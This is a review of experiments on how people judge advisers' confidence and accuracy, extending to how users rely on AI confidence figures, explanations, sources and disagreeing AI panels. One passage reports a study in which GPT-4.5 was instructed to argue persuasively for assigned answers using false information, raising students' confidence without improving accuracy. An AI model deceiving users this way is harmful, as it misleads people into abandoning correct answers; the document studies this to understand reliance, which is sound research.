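The students were much surer after three heads in three spins than after 19 heads in 33, although the longer series is better evidence. In all ten series that included a tail, their median answer was within four percentage points of the share of heads. They seem to have reported how lopsided the sample was rather than how likely the coin was to favour heads. Griffin and Tversky calculated that strength affected the answers nearly six times as much as weight, when the two should have counted equally. On their estimates, doubling the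 number of spins with the same share of heads raised the log-odds implied by the students' answers by about 12%, when it should have doubled them.

The students could see how many spins there were but made little use of the number. So if a hospital prints "based on 20 cases" next to Tool A's 95%, doctors may not read the 95% any differently. Replacing it with a corrected figure should work better, because doctors wouldn't have to adjust for the short record themselves.

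The same bias appears when people judge each other. Students who had just met interviewed one another for five minutes, then predicted how they and their partner would play a game in which each could cooperate or try to take over the other's company. They were about as confident in their predictions about their partner (83%) as in those about themselves (84%), but they were right only 68% of the time about their partner, compared with 81% about themselves. This may be because a five-minute interview can leave a strong impression without providing much evidence.

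*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people read too much into signals that were right 50% to 60% of the time, and too little into signals that were right at least 70% of the time. Both errors were smaller in later rounds and among people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. If doctors behave the same way, they will give too much weight to a tool that barely beats guessing and too little to a very good one.

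Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, varied the strength and weight of evidence separately in two simple perceptual tasks. Response times suggest that people gave strength and weight about equal importance when choosing an answer, but they gave strength too much importance when saying how confident they were. Advice is different from a perceptual task, but if the result carries over, a doctor might side with the right tool and still be too sure of its answer, and so skip a further test that she should have ordered.

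### Two hypotheses about confidence

In 2004, the psychologists Price and Stone proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", treating an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy and knowledge. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes Price and Stone's experiment, in which two advisers gave the probability that each of 24 stocks would rise or fall. The advisers always favoured the same direction, and both were right 18 times out of 24, but one was about 15 percentage points more confident. Participants preferred the more confident adviser.

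This preference has an innocent explanation, which Price and Stone raised in part. Suppose the moderate adviser says 75% every time, the bold one says 90%, and both are right in 18 cases and wrong in six. Someone who compares them case by case will find the bold adviser's figure closer to the outcome three times out of four. The moderate adviser is still better overall, with a Brier score of 0.1875 against 0.21 (lower is better), because the score penalizes the bold adviser's six mistakes much more heavily.

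The rival hypothesis is that people punish confidence that turns out to be unjustified. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this in two experiments on witness credibility, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). A mistake damaged a witness's overall credibility more if he had been confident about the mistaken detail. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a more confident one.

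In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), Tenney, Barbara Spellman and Robert MacCoun asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom people believed depended on whether a witness had been confident about the right things and had good grounds for his beliefs, not on confidence or accuracy alone. In the second experiment, with 105 people, the confident witness lost credibility when people learned of his mistake and regained it when they learned that the mistake was understandable.

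Tenney and colleagues think that people assume an adviser is well calibrated until they learn otherwise. If so, both hypotheses predict that confidence will persuade people who know nothing about an adviser's accuracy. The predictions differ only once people learn how accurate the adviser has been.

### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah and colleagues tested the two hypotheses by varying confidence and accuracy separately. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-length picture. More accurate answers improved their chance of winning $100.

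Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who were either confident or cautious and either accurate or inaccurate. The confident advisers averaged 95% confidence and the cautious ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the accurate advisers always gave the correct weight, the inaccurate ones were always off by 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the true weight each time. For the last five, every adviser gave the correct weight with no confidence figure, and participants got no feedback.

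Participants then rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Accurate advisers averaged 3.84 and inaccurate ones 2.53. Confidence made little difference overall, but it raised the average for accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered it for inaccurate ones from 2.84 to 2.23. So participants marked advisers down for unjustified confidence, but accuracy affected the ratings much more. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.44 for accuracy and 0.09 for the interaction between accuracy and confidence.

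On average, participants moved 84% of the way from their first estimate to the advice if the adviser was accurate and 54% if not. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference. It is a little worrying that participants still moved about halfway towards the advice of someone who had been wrong five times in a row. This may be partly because they believed these advisers had seen a better picture.

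The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback participants got on the adviser's accuracy. One group got free feedback after each photograph, and the results were much like those of the first study. Another group got no feedback and moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser and 60% of the way towards a cautious one, whether or not the adviser was accurate.

Participants without feedback gave confident advisers a credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 for the confident, accurate adviser when participants could see that he was right. But they followed the accurate adviser about as closely without feedback (89% of the way) as with it (84%). People can therefore express reservations about a source and still follow its advice, so a survey of how much doctors trust an AI tool may not show how much they rely on it.

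Participants in the third group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, when a perfect estimate earned two. They bought it about 22% of the time, and 44% of them bought it at least once. Those with a cautious adviser bought it 1.58 times on average, and 53% bought it at least once, compared with 0.63 times and 35% for those with a confident adviser. Confident advisers were again more persuasive, moving people 77% of the way to their advice, compared with 54% for cautious ones.

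Advisers' confidence influenced only the participants who bought no feedback. They moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% towards cautious ones. Participants who bought feedback moved about equally far towards confident and cautious advisers (67% and 68%), but further towards accurate advisers (91%) than inaccurate ones (50%). Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the task.

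Declining to buy feedback wasn't always a mistake. Feedback arrived only after the final estimate, so participants who spent a ticket on the fifth photograph got nothing they could use. This doesn't explain why people checked confident advisers less, since the price and timing were the same for confident and cautious advisers. A doctor with the same tendency would be less likely to call Tool A's developer because Tool A is confident, even though that developer is the one worth calling.

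### Being right and being justified

*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports two online experiments, based on Tenney's car accident scenario, that separate accuracy from justification, since a confident adviser can be wrong despite having good reasons, or right by luck. Two witnesses disagreed about which driver was at fault, but both identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. One was confident about the identification and the other wasn't. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and said whose account they believed. They did this after reading the testimony, again after learning whether the identification was correct, and again after learning how good the witnesses' view had really been.

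In the first experiment, with 108 people, both witnesses picked the wrong man, but the real passenger turned out to be that man's identical twin. In the second, with 109 people, both witnesses picked the right man, but camera footage showed that he had his back to them the whole time.

| What participants knew | Credibility of confident witness | Credibility of cautious witness | Believed confident witness |
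| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both identified the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The two men were identical twins | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Experiment 2: testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both identified the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The confident witness who was wrong about the twin recovered nearly all his credibility, whereas the witness in Tenney's experiment recovered all of it. The confident witness who was right by luck ended less credible than the cautious one. The cautious witness's rating hardly moved in either experiment, so doubting an identification that turned out to be correct didn't hurt his credibility.

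Participants were right to care about justification, because a witness who is certain about a face he couldn't see will probably be just as certain next time, when he may be wrong. The same goes for an AI tool like the hip-fracture model, which was often right for reasons that had little to do with the fracture.

The witnesses disagreed about who had caused the crash, so the passenger's identity was a side issue. Yet the mistake about the passenger cut the share of people who believed the confident witness's account from 63% to 22%. This drop is sensible if a confident error shows that the witness doesn't know the limits of his knowledge, but it may be too harsh if he saw the crash clearly and only glimpsed the passenger.

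The format probably exaggerates how well people do this. Participants rated the same two witnesses three times, and each time the only new information was the fact under study, so they could hardly miss it. *Speaker trustworthiness* also acknowledges that a courtroom setting draws particular attention to accuracy and evidence. A doctor who reads "95%" from an AI tool usually isn't told whether the tool had good grounds for that figure.

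### Judging advisers without feedback

People who never learn the right answer can still learn something about an adviser by comparing the advice with their own opinion. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) suggests that people give most weight to the cases where they feel sure. An adviser's disagreement is a reason to think less of the adviser if you are certain of your answer, but it is much weaker evidence if you are guessing.

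In the first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, and could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Each said "I'm sure" half the time. In each equally accurate pair, one adviser was always right when sure, and the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

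Participants trusted the accurate advisers more and were more influenced by their advice. They also favoured the advisers whose confidence tracked their accuracy, even though all four sounded sure equally often. Feedback made no statistically significant difference. Among the 23 participants who received none, both effects were clear in how far they revised their answers but fell just short of significance in their ratings of the advisers. With groups this small, a moderate benefit from feedback could easily go undetected.

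Participants' own confidence can help them tell a more accurate adviser from a less accurate one. Participants were right about 70% of the time. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will then agree with them in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and one who is right 60% of the time will agree in 54%. That eight-point gap is hard to notice. In cases where a participant is 95% likely to be right, the agreement rates are 77% and 59%, and the 18-point gap is much easier to notice.

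This method fails when the adviser shares the participant's errors. If the participant is right 70% of the time, an adviser who repeats the participant's judgements is also right 70% of the time but always agrees, and so looks better than an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. Looking only at cases where the participant is confident doesn't help, because the first adviser agrees in those too. Pescetelli and Yeung report that when they made the advisers' judgements depend on the participants' own, trust without feedback became distorted as this account predicts.

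A radiologist can use the same method on an AI tool by noticing how often it contradicts her on scans she finds easy. The method works best if the tool was trained on biopsy results. If its labels came from radiologists with similar training to hers, it may repeat their mistakes, and she will take those for good judgement. The method works even less well with a chatbot that has already seen her diagnosis, since its answer may simply follow hers.

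### When confidence stops persuading

Most of these results are consistent with the idea that confidence persuades people until they get clear, easily obtained evidence of whether it is deserved. When feedback was free, the people estimating weights lowered their opinion of overconfident advisers, as the jurors did in Tenney's experiments. They followed the confident adviser when there was no feedback or when they had to give up a lottery ticket to get it.

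Price and Stone's result doesn't fit as well, because their participants saw how all 24 stocks turned out and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues offer several explanations. The participants made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may not have paid much attention. Because each stock either rose or fell, the bold adviser also looked better when judged one stock at a time. And the 15-point gap between the advisers may have been too small to notice, whereas the gap in the weight studies was 65 points.

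The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy matters a great deal for AI. An adviser who was right 95% of the time would be wrong five times in a row only about three times in ten million, so people in the weight studies could see the problem without statistics. AI systems are often overconfident by much less. The decision model Solar Decide, for example, averaged about 98% confidence on exam answers that were right 89% of the time. A user who checked five of those answers would find no mistakes more than half the time, and would then probably trust the model more, even though the feedback was free and accurate.

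Feedback in medicine is also slow and patchy. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, a version of Griffin and Tversky's work published in 2002, lists physicians, lawyers and engineers among the professionals researchers have found overconfident. Weather forecasters are an exception, because they find out almost at once whether it rained. A doctor who leaves a growth alone on a tool's advice may wait years to learn whether the tool was right.

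These experiments are good at isolating causes. Outside the laboratory, confident people are often more accurate, so following them can be reasonable. Because the researchers assigned confidence and accuracy independently, they could tell which one participants were responding to. But the experiments are a poor guide to how large the effects would be in a clinic. Over 90% of the participants in both weight studies were students, and the stakes were a chance of winning $100. Participants in those studies also dealt with only one adviser, while those who read about two witnesses had no expertise of their own.

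Advice from a machine may also differ in kind from a person's. *Speaker trustworthiness* treats confidence as a commitment in which speakers stake their reputation on being right. A program that prints "95%" has no reputation to lose, although its developer does. If people punish overconfidence because they resent a broken commitment, they may be more lenient with software than with a witness, but if they are only tracking reliability, they should treat the two alike.

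## Experiments on how people use one AI system's stated confidence

Chatbots seldom put a probability next to an answer, so users usually have to judge from the text alone how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those judgements with the probability the model had given its own answer, which users couldn't see. Users were too confident in the answers, and their judgements were much worse than the hidden probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Later experiments have tested several ways of displaying confidence that might narrow that gap.

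### Reading confidence from a chatbot's text

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States for six experiments. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own probabilities varied widely. This made the set hard, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right.

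In three of the experiments, participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The hidden probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, meaning they were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about three times in four. Participants' own confidence was higher for the right answer only about six times in ten, not much better than guessing. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. On GPT-3.5's answers, their stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points, the same as for everyone else.

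In the other three experiments, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest contained only the answer and the confidence phrase. Participants' confidence closely followed the phrase used. It also rose with length, but longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). So if two chatbots disagree, the wordier one may seem more reliable just because its developer preferred longer answers.

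Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's hidden probability. In their experiments the wording was unrelated to that probability, so they kept only the judgements where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In this subset, users' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better. This works because people take the wording at face value. But they also did so in the full data, where "I am sure" was unrelated to whether an answer was right, so a badly calibrated model could mislead them just as easily.

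Even matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. Across all the exam-question experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who know a better one or can find out more. These participants could do neither, whereas a doctor can often order another test.

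### Contradictions and sources

A user who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge the explanation or look up the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 US adults each answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither, chosen at random.

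Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. (The wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it was not. Some participants evidently noticed the contradictions and rejected the answers. But ChatGPT had produced the contradictions by accident, and Kim and colleagues didn't assign them at random, so those three questions may have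 been easier to doubt for other reasons. Participants still usually agreed with Theta's answer, even though each contradiction was within a single short paragraph and took no expertise to spot.

Links to sources worked better than explanations. When there was no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. All the sources were real and most were accurate, so this result doesn't apply to chatbots that fabricate references.

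Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. They answered correctly 60.1% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 49.2% when they had links but didn't click. The gap was wider when Theta was wrong (37.0% against 24.2%). Clicking may not have caused the improvement, because participants chose whether to click. Careful people may both check sources and reason better, and anyone may be more likely to check an answer they already doubt. Participants also spent about twice as long on questions where they clicked. To isolate the effect of reading a source, researchers would have to open one automatically for a random half of the answers. The comparison between answers with and without links is better evidence that sources help, because the links were assigned at random.

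### High and low certainty

People check much more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict of true or false, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could open on the same page. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Nearly two thirds (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Convenience may not be the only reason, because participants were also told to evaluate the AI system rather than just answer questions.

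Participants used the verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The certainty figure did not indicate whether a verdict was correct, because the researchers had made half the verdicts at each level wrong. Participants couldn't know that, and many relied on the figure at least a little. They relied more on the documents, using 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, a gap more than twice as large as the one between high and low certainty. They said they had based their decision on the evidence 68% of the time and on the certainty figure 31% of the time. The experiment used only eight claims, so quirks of particular claims could account for part of either gap.

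The certainty figure was also easy to misread as the probability that the verdict was correct. Warren and colleagues calculated it from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible verdicts. Low certainty meant that the probabilities were nearly even, not that the verdict was probably wrong. For example, the system labelled as false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. If that figure were a probability, the claim would be 69% likely to be true, and the system should have given the opposite verdict.

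Easy access to evidence doesn't guarantee that people weigh it well. The researchers left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated documents containing statistics as more credible without knowing where the numbers came from. Of the participants who saw a written explanation, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw only the verdict and certainty. Participants who reported more trust in the system also used the evidence less often. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

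### Where in an answer to mark uncertainty

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among several sound ones, and a single percentage can't show which is which. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from a GPT-4o model, half of them wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of three displays:

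- a bar with one figure for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure
- the full text with uncertain words shaded red

The red shading was meant as a warning, but it made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty information. One possible reason is that when a few words are red, the rest look safe. Agreement rose by similar amounts for right answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the shading did not improve accuracy.

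The diagram, by contrast, didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They clicked fewer links and searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think that these participants used the diagram as a substitute for checking, and one of them wrote that the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The searches they skipped were mostly on questions where the AI was right. They searched on 16% of those questions and on 34% of the ones where it was wrong, while participants without uncertainty information showed no clear difference between the two. So the diagram may have helped people decide which answers to check, but it didn't help them find the correct ones, perhaps because the questions were too hard to settle with a quick search. One participant who described checking carefully and feeling very confident got half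 the questions right.

The single figure for the whole answer did not change agreement or checking. Both it and the diagram made people slightly less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the level of detail, because the displays also differed in other ways. The shading came from the model's token probabilities, while the other two displays used figures that the model stated when asked, and a red highlight looks very different from a diagram. The researchers also left the model's overconfidence uncorrected to test what users would see in practice, so a better-calibrated signal might have helped more.

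### Assistants that are often wrong

In all these experiments, participants had little chance to learn how good the AI was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants that chance. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. After each conversation, students learned the right answer.

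When the helpful assistant disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% of the time in the fourth. The unhelpful assistant's success rate fell from 56% to 35%. The two differed even at the start, before students had any feedback, probably because a true answer is easier to argue for. The widening gap shows that students learned from only a handful of results.

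The fifth conversation covered a question the student had felt very unsure about, and the assistant always disagreed. The unhelpful assistant changed the student's mind 61% of the time, although it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. The rise from 35% doesn't mean that students had forgiven it, because they had been about 91% confident in their first four answers and only 21% confident in their last. People who are nearly guessing would change their minds about 40% of the time by chance, but 61% is still well above that.

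By the end of this last conversation, the assistants had raised students' average confidence from 21% to 76% without improving their accuracy, which went from 51% to 47%.

In a second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the assistants' records made no difference. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the final test harder for the assistant, which now had to talk students out of a correct answer they were 95% confident in. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer.

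| Final question | Feedback | Won over by helpful assistant | Won over by unhelpful assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Student sure and right, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Student sure and right, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

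Feedback protected students from the unhelpful assistant but made them more likely to accept the helpful one's errors. Of the students who had seen the helpful assistant get four questions right, two thirds gave up a correct answer when it argued for a wrong one. This was arguably reasonable, because the assistant had a perfect record and had just corrected each student on two questions about which the student had been very confident. A good track record justifies trust on average, even though that trust lets the rare error through.

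The unhelpful assistant's record should have been just as informative, because if an adviser is always wrong on two-choice questions, students can pick the other option. Students who saw only hints and got feedback seem to have worked this out, since only 6% followed the last hint. After a conversation, 21% did, so a fluent argument can partly outweigh a bad record.

Without feedback, students rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) but followed it just as readily. This seems to contradict Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants learned which human advisers were accurate without being told the answers. The results probably differ because Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student was confidently wrong about half of them. Students therefore could not judge the assistant's accuracy by comparing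 its answers with their own opinions. Outside the laboratory, people who feel sure are usually right more than half the time, so they should be able to learn a little more from such comparisons.

Students could sometimes judge an argument on its merits. On questions where students felt sure, the assistants in the first conversation of the first two experiments succeeded 84% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 57% when arguing for a false one. True answers had no advantage on questions where students felt unsure. People are therefore worst at spotting a bad argument when they are unsure, which is also when they are most likely to ask for advice.

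Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to deceive, so these success rates are probably higher than a mistaken chatbot would achieve in normal use. Still, Jones and colleagues found in a fourth experiment that people relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% versus 65%).

### Whether the calibrated display is the best one

Some researchers disagree that an AI system should display a calibrated figure. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues from 2022, in which people assisted by an AI could make more accurate decisions when it displayed more extreme figures, because they trusted it more. In an invented example, a user starts at 50% and always moves halfway towards the AI's figure. If the AI gives a calibrated 80%, she ends at 65%, and if she needs 70% to act, she wrongly does nothing. If it displays 95% instead, she ends at 72.5% and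 acts. Exaggerating the figure works only for people who discount the advice by about that much, and someone who takes the 95% at face value will be much too sure.

Other research that the paper cites suggests a different conclusion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people use AI predictions best when the AI's confidence is aligned with their own. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's average confidence, which worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident. If people adopt an AI's level of confidence in this way, a more cautious AI might make them better calibrated.

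*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested that idea with 300 novices, who judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the predictions of an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Finally, the novices judged new cells with no AI and no feedback.

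Only the group that saw the overcautious figures became better calibrated. When its members said there was a 95% chance that a cell was a blast, it was one a little over 70% of the time at first and about 83% of the time by the end. The other two groups stayed about as overconfident as before. The recalibrated figures suited an AI that was right 94% of the time, but they were too confident for people who were right about 70% of the time to copy.

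The improvement was in calibration, not discrimination. All three groups became three or four percentage points more accurate, but the paper found no sign that anyone had learned from the cautious figures which cells were hard to judge. Participants had become more cautious about all of them. An overcautious display might therefore harm people who are already underconfident. The test took place in the same session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

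These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each display serves a different purpose. Exaggerated figures may help users who discount advice make better decisions, and muted ones may train overconfident novices to judge without the AI. Neither suits a doctor who has to weigh one tool against another. If a developer mutes a calibrated 95% to 80%, the odds fall from 19:1 to 4:1, and a doctor who doesn't know about the change will give the tool far too little weight. The paper recommends that the calibrated probability stay available and that developers disclose any figure they have altered for teaching.

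### Relying more and judging better

What an AI system displays can change how much people rely on it, or help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with 80 people who answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its probabilities for each option or an explanation.

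| What researchers added to the AI's answer | Users followed the AI when it was right | Users gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation, factual questions (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Links to sources, factual questions (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 73.4% | 21.8% → 31.8% |
| Shading on uncertain words, medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 82.7% → 88.6% | 48.3% → 42.7% |
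| Probabilities, logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 62.5% → 55.0% | 27.5% → 35.0% |
| AI-written explanation, logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

When one column rises and the other falls, as with the shaded words, users have mainly become more or less willing to follow the AI. Whether that helps depends on the AI's accuracy. If people reacted to the shading in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, shading would raise users' accuracy from 79% to 84% with an AI that is right 90% of the time, but lower it from 59% to 56% with one that is right 30% of the time. Choosing a display like this sensibly therefore requires already knowing how accurate the AI is.

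Explanations of logic questions and links to sources raised the figures in both columns, so users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result for logic questions comes from groups of only 20 people, and it doesn't hold for every kind of reasoning. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, which gave 27 people visual puzzles, explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate.

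The difference may come from what users could check. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation and find the faulty one. Most of Theta's explanations offered facts that participants could test only by opening a source. A percentage gives users nothing to check. It can give a user reason to be careful, but to find out whether a particular answer is wrong, she needs an explanation she can examine, a source she can open, or another test.

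## Experiments in which several AI systems disagree

A second AI system gives a user something to check the first one against. If two systems give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the user knows, without opening a source or following an argument, that one of them is wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show which one. Users may work that out, or they may just become warier of AI in general.

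### Adding a second opinion

Research on disagreement between AI systems began with second opinions. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdict on each review, and the model was right on 15 of the 20. Some also saw a second opinion from one of nine crowd workers who had judged the same reviews earlier. Three of these workers had agreed with the AI on 77% of reviews, three on 50% and three on 30%.

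In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. When the opinions came from the workers who usually agreed with the AI, participants followed its wrong verdicts about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right ones about 6 points more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly, because the AI was right three times in four, so participants had three times as many right verdicts to reject as wrong ones to follow. If both effects stayed the same size whatever the AI's accuracy, these second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

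The second opinions were also less accurate than the AI. The published agreement rates imply that the workers who usually agreed with the AI were right on 72% of reviews, and that those who seldom agreed were right on only 42%, which is worse than guessing. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 57% of the time if the worker was one of the three who agreed with it most often, and nearly three quarters of the time otherwise. Yet a contrary opinion made participants less likely to follow the AI whether or not the AI was right. The least accurate workers reduced reliance on the AI the most, because they contradicted it most often. Participants could not know how accurate the workers were, so it was reasonable to give their opinions some weight, but doing so made participants doubt the AI more without improving their judgement.

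In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model, which made no significant difference. But the opinions were still the crowd workers' judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how people handle two real AI systems, which may fail on the same cases.

A third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request, and only 75 participants asked for one. The 31 who received opinions from the workers who usually agreed with the AI followed 47% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for similar participants who had no such option, and their underreliance didn't rise significantly. This result is more promising, but the group was small and self-selected. Lu and colleagues matched people on age, education and similar traits, but those who ask for a second opinion may differ in other ways, such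 as how much they care about being right. The other 44, who received opinions from the workers who seldom agreed with the AI, became less likely to follow its right verdicts too.

### Majorities and lone dissenters

With more than two AI systems, users can count votes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people in Japan, 260 of whom received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. Participants made a prediction, read each AI's prediction with a short explanation, and then predicted again. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and they gave no confidence figures.

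Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one AI and 68% with three. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no significant difference to accuracy. Panels of five weren't significantly better than a single AI on any task.

Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time in a panel of three and 84% in a panel of five. These AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared errors, which would reduce the gain from voting. Even so, participants got little of the predicted benefit from larger panels.

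People's responses depended heavily on whether all three AIs on the panel agreed. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task and panel | Switched when the majority was right | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income, two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 42% |
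| Reoffending, two to one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating, two to one | 37% | 65% |

When all three AIs wrongly contradicted a participant's correct answer about someone's income, the participant kept it only 21% of the time. A single dissenting AI raised this to 60%, but also roughly halved the rate at which participants accepted a correct majority. As in the experiments with film reviews, disagreement among the AIs made people keep their own answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong.

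Some of this is sensible. Suppose each AI is right 70% of the time, the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and the AIs' errors are independent. A unanimous panel of three would then be right 93% of the time. A two-to-one or three-to-two majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as one AI alone, because each dissenter cancels one of the majority's votes. Although the two splits should therefore be equally informative, on all three tasks participants became more accurate after seeing a two-to-one split but did not improve significantly after a three-to-two split.

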